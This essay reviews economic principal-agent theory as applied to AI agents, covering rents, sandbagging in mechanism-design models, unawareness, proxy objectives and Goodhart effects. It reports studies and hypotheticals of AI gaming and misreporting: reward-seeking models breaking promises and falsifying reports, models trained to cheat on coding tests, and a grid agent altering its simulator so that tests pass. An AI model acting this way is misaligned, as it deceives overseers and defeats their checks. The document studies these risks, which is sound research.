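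In this example, the share λ rises from 17% to 100% with no change in what the managers can earn for their clients. This clearly departs from proportional scaling but stays within Shah's bound. More capable managers don't help investors in the long run either. If managers became able to earn $150 in each period, a faithful one would add $75. Complexity and rents would rise again until they offset the whole improvement, returning the investor to $150. Hanson's suggestion that principals gain when the pool of agents becomes more capable would then be true only temporarily.

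Biais and Landier compared their predictions with pay at large American listed companies between 2010 and 2016. They measured complexity by how many functions an executive had and how often the string "complex" appeared in a company's annual report. Across 180 industries, pay grew about 12 percentage points more where complexity increased by one standard deviation more. It grew about 8 points less where staff turnover was one standard deviation higher, which fits the model because high turnover makes it harder to postpone pay. Biais and Landier describe these figures as illustrative and don't claim that complexity caused the increases. Executives with complicated jobs may also be paid more because few people can do them, and the data don't show how much of the pay was rent.

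It is uncertain how well the model applies to AI. An AI system doesn't choose a career, but the companies that build such systems do choose how complex to make them and how easy their work is to check. The part of the model most relevant to Hanson's argument is probably the ceiling on rents, which is set by how well investors could do alone. Biais and Landier expect rents to be higher when investing alone pays badly. In the example with returns of $125, suppose the investor had become less skilled at managing money, so that investing alone was worth only $100. The rent could then rise to $87.50, and the investor would keep $100.

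The loss is still bounded, but the investor is $50 worse off than investors were when they could manage for themselves. People who hand their work to AI systems could end up in the same position if they lose the skills to take it back, or if rivals who use AI make working without it unprofitable. The option to refuse would still cap their loss in the economists' sense, but that option would be worth less and less.

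## When the agent is more capable than the principal

Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things equal. The standard models are a poor test of whether they do because, as Christiano pointed out in his reply, they treat the principal as infinitely smart too.

### Intelligence as information

Christiano expected that if economists dropped this assumption, they would find that a gap in intelligence hurts the principal about as much as a gap in information. He reasoned that the principal could in principle work out much of what economists model as hidden information. Suppose a café owner and an accountant have the same receipts and the same tax code. The owner could claim an $8,000 deduction, but only the accountant is able to spot it, and finding it would take a tedious evening. If the accountant goes home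 early and reports that there was nothing to claim, the owner is as badly off as if the accountant had hidden a document needed to find the deduction.

Hanson's answer is that only information such as an agent's knowledge of its own effort causes agency failures. This is hard to apply to the accountant, whose advantage is knowledge of tax law, because an owner who doesn't know tax law can't tell how much effort the accountant made. An owner who knew the law would notice if the accountant had skipped the work. A wider gap in understanding can therefore create the kind of hidden information that Hanson agreed was harmful.

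However, Christiano's comparison also supports Hanson's argument. If being less intelligent were like being less informed, agents might earn larger rents, but the principal's option to refuse would still protect it on average. A principal ends up worse off than it would be without an agent only if it is mistaken as well as uninformed.

In the effort example from the previous section, a slacking agent succeeded 40% of the time, and the principal had to offer a bonus of 25 to make hard work worthwhile. Suppose the principal wrongly believes that slackers succeed only 20% of the time. A bonus of 16.7 then looks sufficient, and the principal expects to keep about 67 on average. In fact the agent slacks and the principal keeps about 33. If the principal could have made 50 without an agent, delegating on these terms was a mistake that a fully rational principal would have avoided. The loss is modest,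 though, and a principal who expected four successes in five and got two would soon notice. Without perfect rationality, the principal's loss has no guaranteed limit, and its size depends on how much damage each mistake does and whether there is time to correct it.

### The search for models with a weaker principal

Hanson told Christiano that economists had some models in which a principal of limited rationality faces a perfectly rational agent, and that rents in these models weren't hugely higher. Such models would be the best evidence available for Hanson's position.

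Wei Dai asked for the references in November 2019, in the comments on Bergal's *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (2019), a post introducing the AI Impacts interview. Hanson replied that the literature was vast and linked to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". Dai had already looked through the five review papers cited in Hanson's original post and found nothing. Hanson then suggested adding "bounded rationality" to the search and linked to three papers. Another commenter, habryka, reported that all three had either a perfectly rational principal and a less rational agent, or two equally limited sides. When someone else asked about a very limited principal facing a fully rational agent, Hanson answered that he wasn't sure what "very limited" meant (*All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*).

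For their 2020 review, Carlier and Davidson searched again and consulted several contract theorists. They found two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, though one of them allowed either side to be less rational. The economist Takuro Yamashita agreed that such models were rare, and a review of research on contracts and psychology also described them as rare. Carlier and Davidson didn't describe how they searched, so it's hard to judge how much they could have missed.

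They thought the gap had a mundane explanation. Economists don't often model limited rationality, and when they do, they usually model a firm dealing with a less sophisticated customer or employee. The firm writes the contract, so by convention it is the principal. For example, a bank might offer a customer a credit card with no interest for six months, and the customer might wrongly expect to clear the balance by then. The customer can end up worse off than without the card. Economists know, then, that the less rational side can lose from a deal it freely accepted, though they have rarely made that side the principal.

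Hanson's claim about the models has no known support, but the lack of models doesn't show that the losses would be large. It might count slightly in his favour, since economists would have had good reason to model the gap in ability between agent and principal if hiring doctors and lawyers regularly ruined people. But licensing boards, courts and second opinions also protect patients and clients, so their experience doesn't isolate the effect of that gap.

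### Agents that can hide what they can do

By 2026 economists had begun to build the kind of models Hanson asked for. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) consider an AI agent whose principal doesn't know what the agent wants, what it can do or what it knows about the world. They use mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to design rules that get people with private information to do what the designer wants. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that this field already has definitions for several terms AI researchers have coined for agents with hidden goals.

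In the model, the principal first commits to a scheme of rewards and prohibitions. The agent makes a report about itself and receives a recommended plan based on that report. The agent then learns something about the situation that the principal can't see, and acts. Here, a report can be a test score or a record of good behaviour on probation, since developers use both to decide what a system may do.

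The crucial assumption is that an agent can hide ability but can't fake it. An agent that can solve a hard problem can fail it on purpose, but one that can't solve it can't pass. The main result is a *revelation principle*: whatever a principal can achieve with any scheme, they can also achieve with one in which every kind of agent does best by reporting honestly and then following the recommendation. The principal can therefore ignore all other schemes when looking for the best one. But such a scheme must also deter an agent from pretending to be weak and then doing something a weak agent couldn't.

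Bergemann and colleagues also give an exact test for whether rewards can make a given plan work. Take two kinds of agent, *A* and *B*, and let *G*(*A*, *B*) be what *A* would get out of the treatment meant for *B*. If each can imitate the other, honesty requires that

*G*(*A*, *A*) + *G*(*B*, *B*) ≥ *G*(*A*, *B*) + *G*(*B*, *A*).

The two kinds must not gain in total by swapping treatments. If they would, extra rewards can't solve the problem, because a bonus attached to one treatment goes to whoever takes it. With more than two kinds of agent, the same must hold for every loop of imitation that leads back to where it started. (A similar condition governs what the agent does with the information it receives later.)

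But if *A* is more capable than *B*, then *B* can't imitate *A*, so there is no loop and this condition no longer applies. The principal can get *A* to show what it can do by offering a large enough reward. So an agent's ability to play dumb need not make the principal worse off, if the principal can offer unlimited rewards. The principal will find it harder to separate agents that have equal ability but different aims.

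In the paper's example of *sandbagging*, or underperforming on purpose, the principal can only permit or forbid actions. The right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the agent sees which it is. A biased agent wants to overshoot it by *b*. The principal can set an upper limit on the action, and its loss is the square of the gap between the action taken and the right one. If the principal knew *b*, the best limit would be 1 − *b* or the highest action the agent could take, whichever is lower.

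Suppose a landlord hires an agent to handle repairs that should cost anywhere from $0 to $1,000. Half of the agents are faithful, and the other half always want to spend $500 more than necessary. Without an agent, the landlord would do best to spend $500 on every repair. The best spending limit for a biased agent is also $500, but the agent would then spend $500 every time, so it adds nothing. A landlord who could tell the agents apart would therefore get the full benefit from the faithful half and none from the rest, so λ, the share of the agents' potential value that the landlord loses, would average 50%. If the landlord can't tell them apart, the best single limit is about $646 and λ rises to 65%.

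Suppose some agents can handle budgets up to $1,000 and others only up to $900, and the landlord can test for this. If the more capable agents are the faithful ones, the landlord can give a $1,000 limit to those who pass and $500 to the rest. The biased agents would like the higher limit but can't pass. If the more capable agents are the biased ones, the landlord would want to give the higher limit to those who fail, so the biased agents would fail on purpose to get it. The landlord then has to go back to a $646 limit for everyone.

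| | λ if the landlord can tell the agents apart | λ with a test | λ with no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agents are faithful | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Abler agents are biased | 50% | 65% | 65% |

Bergemann and colleagues prove the general version. If bias falls as ability rises, the principal does as well as if they knew everything about the agent. If bias rises with ability, testing agents works no better than setting the same limit for all of them. If agents of medium ability are the most biased, the principal should set one limit for that group and a higher one for the most capable agents, who can prove their ability.

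Hanson's claim holds in this model if "other things equal" is taken literally. With bias held fixed, a more capable agent never leaves the principal worse off. But the claim depends heavily on that condition, because if more capable agents are also more biased, the principal can't use tests to find that out and respond.

The average loss stays bounded too, since the landlord can always set a limit of $500, but individual losses can be higher. Under the $646 limit, a landlord who gets a biased agent has a λ of about 112% and would have done better without an agent. If agents could ignore the limit, a more capable biased agent would cause a larger loss, with λ reaching 200% for one able to spend up to $1,000 and 300% for one able to spend up to $1,500.

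The model can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because it assumes that prohibitions hold. It also assumes that the principal knows the range of possible agents and how common each kind is. It requires a scheme to make honesty one stable outcome, but does not require it to rule out worse ones. Bergemann and colleagues describe their examples as deliberately stylised.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) ask instead what a principal can secure in the best and worst cases. Their AI makes a risky decision, such as whom to treat, and may be on the principal's side or against it. The principal can limit how many people the AI treats and how much it learns about them. A cautious principal delegates only the cases with the most uncertain outcomes, while one who accepts more risk also delegates more predictable cases. The best restrictions on information might let the AI learn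 a lot about who would benefit from treatment but little about who would be harmed, because a hostile AI could exploit information about harm. These limits let the principal choose how large the worst loss can be, but they also reduce the benefit from a friendly AI.

Another of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, in which a weak monitor supervises a strong agent, is more favourable to Hanson. The monitor can't see what the right action is and couldn't take it anyway, but it can see how biased the agent is. The monitor may be biased too. Even so, the principal can design a menu of reward schedules from which the monitor will always pick one that leads the agent to do exactly what the principal wants. The agency loss is zero despite the gap in ability. This result depends on the monitor being able to identify the agent's aims, and on rewards affecting the agent as the principal expects.

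### Asymmetric understanding

Bergemann and colleagues point out that an auctioneer can raise money without understanding how the human brain produces choices. They suggest that a principal could likewise manage an AI through incentives without knowing how it works inside. But the auctioneer does know what a bid is and roughly what bidders want.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, written for the annual central banking conference at Jackson Hole, the Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) argues that people may face *asymmetric understanding* with AI agents, where the agent acts on a picture of the world that the principal can't translate into familiar concepts. This goes further than asymmetric information, where one side knows facts that the other doesn't but both describe the world in the same terms. A used-car dealer may know that the gearbox is failing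 when the buyer doesn't, but both know what a failing gearbox is. The gap in understanding is also one-sided, because AI agents can learn how people think and respond.

In that case, people could not fully state the agent's objective in their own terms or check it from outside. Brunnermeier concludes that misalignment would become undetectable, whereas in the usual models a contract can deal with it. People would also lose some of the protection they have when they rely on human experts. A patient can't assess a surgeon's reasoning, but other surgeons can, and institutions give the patient a way to trust their judgement. If no human expert could follow an AI agent's reasoning, nobody could assess it for the people relying on the agent.

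The older framework can account for some of the loss that comes from being unable to read an agent. If an agent has complete freedom in Bergemann and colleagues' model, the principal's average loss is the square of the agent's average bias plus the variance of the bias, which measures how uncertain the principal is about it. The landlord's loss from an agent that certainly overspends by $300 is half the average loss from one that is equally likely to overspend by $600 or not at all. Being unable to read an agent therefore increases the loss even when the average bias stays the same, but this is still ordinary uncertainty, and the landlord can allow for it.

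Brunnermeier makes the stronger claim that people may not be able to do even that. This seems too strong for tasks whose results people can judge. A landlord who doesn't understand a repair agent's methods can still see whether the roof leaks. The claim is more persuasive where results take years to appear, or where people would need the agent's help to interpret them. Brunnermeier also notes that explainability is a matter of degree, and that language models share at least some concepts with people because they learn about the world from human writing. He presents asymmetric understanding as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and judges that AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the risks.

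### Experiments on more capable models

Theory does not settle whether real AI systems become more or less faithful as they become more capable. In an early experiment on language models, *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023), Phelps and Ranson told a shopping chatbot to act in its customer's interests and also to represent a company. In one scenario the company was Shell, which the instructions associated with a firm belief in fossil fuels, and the customer wanted an electric car if possible. The chatbot had to choose between a Tesla and a petrol-driven Porsche. In the other scenario the company was OpenAI, and the customer preferred a Nazi propaganda film to a romantic comedy.

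Phelps and Ranson varied whether the customer, the company, both or neither would see the chatbot's explanation of its choice. An opportunistic agent would be more inclined to favour the company when the customer couldn't see the explanation. They ran 960 trials, half with GPT-3.5 and half with the more capable GPT-4. The chatbot consistently refused to supply the propaganda film and sometimes overrode the customer's choice of car. GPT-3.5 responded more to who would see its explanation, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its existing values.

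This is mild evidence for Hanson, since the more capable model was less sensitive to an opportunity to hide its reasons. It is only mild because the experimenters wrote the conflict of loyalties into the instructions, many principals would approve of refusing to supply Nazi propaganda, and both models are long out of date.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides a more demanding test. It examines whether reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and an automated grader scores its attempts, teaches the model to please the grader instead of the people it works for. A faithful model and a grader-pleasing one act alike whenever the grader rewards what people want, so the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's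 leadership wanted the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. If both copies followed the grader's supposed wishes, the model was seeking reward.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished work, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's figures were 40% and 24%. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, also showed a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

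The researchers repeated the comparison with trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Results changed little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

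Whether more training made the model less faithful depended on what it believed its grader valued. When it believed the grader valued honesty, the late version kept its promise more reliably than the early one. So the late version is better for a principal whose grader rewards the right things, much as Hanson would expect, but worse for one whose grader rewards the wrong things. The invented documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets pushed the early version's rate of broken promises well below its usual level. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the models respond to than of how often they would break promises in ordinary use.

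More reinforcement learning also doesn't necessarily mean more intelligence. Højmark and colleagues tested two openly available models before and after other researchers had trained them to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Because this training rewarded cheating, the increases most likely came from a change in what the models pursued rather than from greater intelligence. That fits Hanson's claim about intelligence by itself, but developers make models more capable partly through reinforcement learning, so in practice a model's intelligence and what it pursues can change together.

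Comparisons between released models are harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which the testing organisation METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up. One model's record doesn't establish a trend, and METR could count only the cheating it detected. A cheating rate is also different from an agency loss. To estimate λ, researchers would need to compare the model with an equally capable one known to be faithful, which nobody has.

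## Harm the principal did not foresee or measure

The option to refuse protects a principal who can predict what the agent will do. It helps much less when the principal doesn't know that a harmful action is possible, or gives the agent an objective that leaves out something important. The principal can then accept a deal that looks good and lose far more than the task was worth.

### A shortcut nobody thought of

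The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic as carbon dioxide levels rise. The machine develops a catalyst that sets off a very fast reaction between ocean and atmosphere. The oceans recover, but people slowly suffocate because the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air.

A small change to the earlier hidden-effort example gives the same kind of result. In that example, success was worth 100, hard work cost the agent 10 and succeeded 80% of the time, and a bonus of 25 left the principal with 60 on average. Suppose the agent can also take a shortcut that requires as much effort as hard work, always succeeds, and later causes the principal damage of *D*. An agent that takes the shortcut always collects the bonus, so it earns 15 after the cost of effort instead of 10, and the principal is left with 75 − *D*. If *D*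 is 1,000, the agent gains 5 and the principal ends up 925 worse off than if it had hired no one. A faithful agent would have left the principal with 70, so the loss relative to that is 995, about 14 times as much. The model sets no upper limit on *D*, so the loss could be far larger.

A larger bonus wouldn't help, because the shortcut earns the bonus more reliably than honest work does. But a principal who knew about the shortcut could pay no bonus. The agent would then slack, and the principal would keep 40 on average. Knowing about the shortcut limits the loss from it to 20, however large *D* is. If *D* were 1,000, even a principal who only suspected such a shortcut would do better to drop the bonus, as long as they thought the chance that it existed was more than about 2%.

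An unaware principal has no such suspicion. Zhao (2010), in *Unawareness and Contracts*, distinguishes unawareness from uncertainty, in which people know that there is something they don't know. The results won't alert the principal either, at least until the damage arrives, because an agent using the shortcut has a better record than an honest one.

### What models of unawareness can show

Carlier and Davidson concluded that most principal-agent models assume this risk away, since the principal knows every action open to the agent. The assumption is built into the usual economic description of knowledge. Zhao sets out a proof by Dekel and colleagues that this description leaves no room for unawareness at all. People can't know that they are unaware of a particular thing, because they would need to have it in mind. This is true in every possible situation, and the usual description assumes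 that people know whatever is true in every possible situation, so they would have to know this too. But someone who is unaware of a thing doesn't know even that much about it, so the description is consistent only if nobody is ever unaware of anything. Economists needed a new framework to model unawareness, and two groups independently developed one in 2006.

The modest losses in standard models are therefore no evidence against accidents like Russell's. But Carlier and Davidson doubted that adding unawareness to the models would teach anyone much, because the results would mostly reflect the modeller's assumptions. They asked the microeconomist Daniel Garrett about an AI system rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide. Garrett replied that it is easy to write down a model in which the principal thinks that capturing carbon is the only way to earn the reward, and so may end up rewarding a chemical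 reaction that kills everyone. He suggested that economists give the case little attention because the conclusion is so immediate, and warned against reading their work as showing that such incentives cannot occur.

The shortcut example has the weakness Carlier and Davidson describe: the damage is large only because *D* is large. They found the same weakness in a published model of an employee who can inflate short-run performance in a way that later harms the employer. The employer doesn't know this is possible, so the employee gains and the employer loses. Zhao's *Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (2008) allows for more complicated mistakes, in which either side may be unaware of an action and the principal may also misjudge what the agent is aware of. But nobody can use a model to find out whether the designers of a real system have overlooked something. The AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks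 that simple terms in the objective would easily rule out harmful actions. Carlier and Davidson pointed out that LeCun could not learn from any agency model whether those terms covered everything.

Hanson replied that real agency relations contain plenty of unawareness, so if it explained a large share of real agency problems, economists would have good reason to include it in their models. He argued that critics must therefore claim either that unawareness of AI agents' options is very different in type or scale from ordinary unawareness, or that modelling unawareness would be a valuable contribution to economics, in which case they should produce the models. He also rejected the complaint that the conclusions follow too directly from the assumptions, because the same is true of supply and demand.

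Hanson is right that unawareness is common. Zhao's examples include people who buy a printer without considering the price of cartridges, and an insurer that delays payments in a way the customer never thought about. Hotel guests may be surprised by the cost of phone calls and in-room films. These surprises are annoying but seldom ruinous, though that may be because hotels and printer makers can't do much damage, and because their tricks are new only to the customer. Other people have met them before and have responded with reviews, laws and standard contracts.

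Carlier and Davidson accepted that the classic story of a sudden superintelligence needs a principal who is far more unaware than in human cases, and that this counts against the story. They added that a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would fairly naturally produce such unawareness. So the disagreement is partly about how suddenly the gap opens. If AI agents improve slowly, people have a better chance of discovering new kinds of shortcut while the damage is small. The damage also depends on what the agents control, which has little to do with how surprising their actions are.

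### Listing what the agent may do

*Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2023) studies a principal who has never heard of some of the agent's options. A simple way to rule out these unknown actions is to write a contract that lists what the agent may do, because a contract that lists only what the agent may not do allows every action the principal doesn't know about.

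The agent can still gain by hiding some options. Suppose a purchasing manager buys machines for a firm. The right price for a job is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000, only the manager knows what it is, and the manager always wants to spend $100 more. As in the earlier landlord example, the firm's loss is the square of the difference between the right price and the price paid. If the firm knew about every machine on the market, it would set a limit of $900. The manager does best to hide every machine priced between about $817 and $983. The firm would prefer a limit between those two prices, but it doesn't know of any machines in that range, so it is just willing to permit the one at $983.

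This cuts the manager's own average loss by about two-thirds, but the share λ that the firm loses rises only from 10.4% to 11.5%. The firm understands everything it has approved, though it doesn't know what it is missing.

Auster and Pavoni also surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors and found that less knowledgeable investors were offered fewer products and saw those products as more extreme. This matches the model's prediction and supports Hanson's point that advisers already exploit unawareness without ruining most clients. A contractor can also gain when the principal underestimates it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) finds that when the only agents a principal has overlooked are those with lower costs, no agent tells her about them. A roofer with a cheap new material would keep the savings, and the customer could overpay by at most the price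 of the roof.

Letting an AI agent run any command on a computer except a few forbidden ones is less safe than giving it a list of permitted actions. But a list of permitted actions also rules out the new methods that make a capable agent valuable, and it works only if the principal understands what the permitted actions do. Auster and Pavoni assume that the principal fully understands any option the agent reveals. But in Russell's example, the operators might have approved the catalyst by name without knowing what it would do to the air.

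People who see fewer dangers may also delegate more. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) describes a model by Lei and Zhao in which principals who are unaware of more contingencies delegate a larger set of projects. If this carries over to AI, the people most at risk from an unknown action would be the least likely to use their option to refuse.

### Leaving something out of the objective

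An agent that pursues a proxy omitting part of what the principal wants can harm the principal, even if the principal knows every action open to the agent. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when this damage is unlimited.

In their model, the world has several attributes that a person values, such as a video site's revenue and the well-being of its users. More of any attribute is better, but they all draw on shared resources, so beyond some point getting more of one means giving up some of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers some but not all of the attributes. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy until it can't be raised any further.

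Suppose a town has $100 million in reserves and lets an AI system manage the money. The system's score counts spending on public services but ignores the reserves. For simplicity, the town values services and reserves in the same way. Having $0 of either is worth 0 points, the first $50 million is worth 50, and each further $50 million closes half of the remaining gap to 100. Each $50 million of debt doubles the gap, so a debt of $50 million is worth −100 and one of $100 million is worth −300.

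| Spending on services ($ million) | Reserves ($ million) | Value of services | Value of reserves | Total value to the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 150 | −50 | 87.5 | −100 | −12.5 |
| 200 | −100 | 93.8 | −300 | −206.3 |

The score improves in every row. The town is better off at first, then back where it started, and then much worse off.

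Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with any incomplete proxy under two conditions. In their model, *U* is the person's utility and *C* is the use of resources, and a state of the world is feasible when *C* is at most zero. Both functions are continuous and increase with every attribute.

1. For every level *u*, the set of states that are feasible and have a utility of at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
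2. At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

When the first condition holds, then for any level of utility, however terrible, fully optimising the proxy brings utility to that level or lower if the missing attribute can fall far enough. When the first condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy. The usual reason the first condition holds is diminishing returns. It holds if the benefits and resource costs of the attributes add up, another unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the extra benefit per unit of resources never rises and eventually shrinks towards zero.

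The town meets these requirements, so how badly it can do depends on the second condition, which here is its borrowing limit. If the system can't borrow, the worst result is 75 points, the same as at the start. With a limit of $100 million, it is −206.3. The popular summary of the theorem, that optimising an incomplete proxy is arbitrarily harmful, is therefore true only if the things left out can become arbitrarily bad.

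### Revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some precautions work, under the added assumptions that *U* and *C* are smooth, that each extra unit of an attribute brings no more benefit than the one before, and that resource costs don't fall as an attribute grows.

The most direct remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy leaves out, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the missing attributes may be numerous and unknown, and the ban can rule out worthwhile trade-offs. In the town example, a system that had to leave the reserves alone could not spend anything.

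Another remedy is to review the results regularly and then change the proxy or switch the robot off. This doesn't help against a robot that can wreck something important for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from an attribute missing from the proxy goes into the ones it is improving. If the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at the margin, and the robot moves slowly enough between reviews, each step makes the person better off. A town that reviewed its finances after every $10 million the system spent would stop at $50 million, where it reaches its maximum of 100 points. If it waited until the system had spent $150 million, it would already be worse off than if it had never used the system.

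If the robot combines these precautions, trading only the most valuable attribute against the least valuable one, holding everything else fixed and getting a new proxy at each review, the process ends at the best feasible state. But the person has to notice what happens to attributes that the proxy doesn't measure, and the robot must not interfere with the reviews. In Christiano's scenario, both conditions gradually fail.

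Harm that appears late is particularly easy to miss. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant whose user becomes dissatisfied and leaves. The process ends there for the assistant, so it doesn't count anything that happens afterwards, but a disruptive answer may keep costing the user money. A review at the end of each task wouldn't catch these later losses.

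### How people fill the gaps in contracts

Incomplete instructions are normal between people too. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a misspecified objective to what economists call an incomplete contract, which doesn't state what should happen in every circumstance. People drafting a contract may fail to think of something, decide a clause isn't worth the trouble, or leave out a term because no court could check whether it was met. Designers of AI objectives omit things for much the same reasons.

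When an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only one, a strong reward for that one draws effort away from the others. Economists have shown that the principal may do better to keep that reward weak. The town, for example, might pay a human treasurer a flat salary instead of a commission on public works. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the lesson for AI that focusing only on the measurable task may worsen performance on the unmeasurable one.

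Law and custom also add a great deal to human contracts. Courts read implied terms into them, and people know from custom what the other side would obviously object to. A treasurer whose contract mentioned only services would still know not to bankrupt the town, and would expect a lawsuit or disgrace for doing so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers try to build AI systems that fill gaps as people do, by drawing on these shared norms and institutions.

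This outside help makes people's mostly good experience with human agents a weaker guide to AI, because an AI agent may not respond to laws and norms. Language models do learn about those norms from human writing, so they can probably predict that a town wouldn't want to go bankrupt, which a simple score-maximising program could not. But a system can predict what a principal would object to without being motivated to avoid it, and training on a score can reward the system for ignoring that information.

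### Rare errors in the measurement

A proxy may also cover the right things but measure them with error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when training strongly optimizes such a proxy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A teacher who picks the highest-scoring essays from an enormous pile will very likely get good ones if the marks are usually within a few points of correct. But if a fault in the marking software occasionally adds thousands of points at random, the top essays will be the ones that triggered the fault, and they will be no better than average.

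Kwa and colleagues write the score as true utility plus an error. The outcome depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. If the tail is light, as with the careful marker, and the error is independent of true utility, selecting for ever higher scores can raise true utility without limit. If the tail is heavy enough compared with that of true utility, as with the faulty software, the same selection eventually returns average true utility to its level before selection.

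As a safeguard, developers often penalise a model for straying from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this isn't enough when the error in the model's score is heavy-tailed. A model that behaves normally 99% of the time can raise its average score by about 100 points if the other 1% of its outputs score 10,000 points too high. It can get the same increase from a million-point error in one of every 10,000 outputs, while straying even less. The average score can grow without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero.

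Despite the title, this loss is not catastrophic as defined here. When the error is independent of true utility, the result falls to the level of the original model but no lower. If the principal would have that level without delegating, λ is 100%, and delegating leaves the principal no better or worse off.

The outcome could be worse if the flawed outputs were themselves harmful. The KL penalty result shows only that utility ends up no higher than the original model's. If the one output in 10,000 lowered utility by a million points, average utility would fall by 100. Kwa and colleagues note that the error probably isn't independent of utility in practice, and they cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model as a reason extreme optimisation could make things worse than before.

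They also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The scores appeared mostly light-tailed. When they searched for unusual inputs with very high scores, they found only modest gains, and the text was so improbable that the KL penalty would deter a model from producing it. This is reassuring about those two small models, but it is weak evidence about scores that depend on results in the outside world, such as profit, where extreme values are more common.

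### A result that does fall below the starting point

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a capable agent with a fixed proxy objective does worse than one that acts at random. Its example is an AI system that maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading is too high, so the system raises the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which leaves the grid vulnerable to a catastrophic blackout. A system that made random changes would be fairly harmless, because it would be unlikely to write code that anyone would accept.

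The main theorem sets a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a safe proxy must contain. In a simple version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent can bring about only some of them. Let *a* be the chance that any given outcome is attainable, *s* the share of outcomes that are safe, and *t* the chance of a safe result that the designer wants, where *t* is greater than *s*. The proxy must contain at least

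(1/*a*) × [*t* log(*t*/*s*) + (1 − *t*) log((1 − *t*)/(1 − *s*))]

bits, with logarithms to base 2. The part in square brackets measures how hard it is to pick out safe outcomes. The factor 1/*a* arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which of them the agent will be able to reach, and so needs a long list of alternatives.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants a safe result half the time. The minimum is then about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is roughly the plain text of a novel and isn't prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers: describing a single outcome of the grid software might take terabytes, and a sufficient list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Whether the theorem is alarming therefore depends on quantities that nobody has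 measured.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences are more connected than that, since someone who learns that a blackout in Leeds would be bad can guess that one in Sheffield would be too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value but the value of one group reveals nothing about another's. They argue that the information needed could remain enormous, because an agent that can't reach one outcome in a group may well be unable to reach the others. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation for later work.

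The result bears directly on Hanson's claim that greater intelligence, other things equal, doesn't make agents worse. Here a harmless agent becomes disastrous for the principal when its capability increases and its objective stays the same. But Marklund and colleagues also prove that, with even a little information about preferences, there is normally some proxy and some limited degree of optimisation that do better than an uninformed agent. They call this Goldilocks' law because, as in the town example, moderate optimisation helps but too much does harm.

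The theorem applies to an objective fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues say designers should be able to do better by updating the objective as they watch the agent, but leave open when that would be enough. They also note that developers usually release a model that no longer learns, and that such a model may not pursue any objective so single-mindedly.

### Two centuries of proxies

If optimising proxies were as dangerous as these models suggest, history should show some sign of it. The AI researcher Ben Garfinkel, whose objection Carlier and Davidson report, pointed out that life has kept getting better since the industrial revolution, even though people seem to have used more and more proxies and optimised them more heavily. Firms, for example, pursue profit, and governments pursue economic growth.

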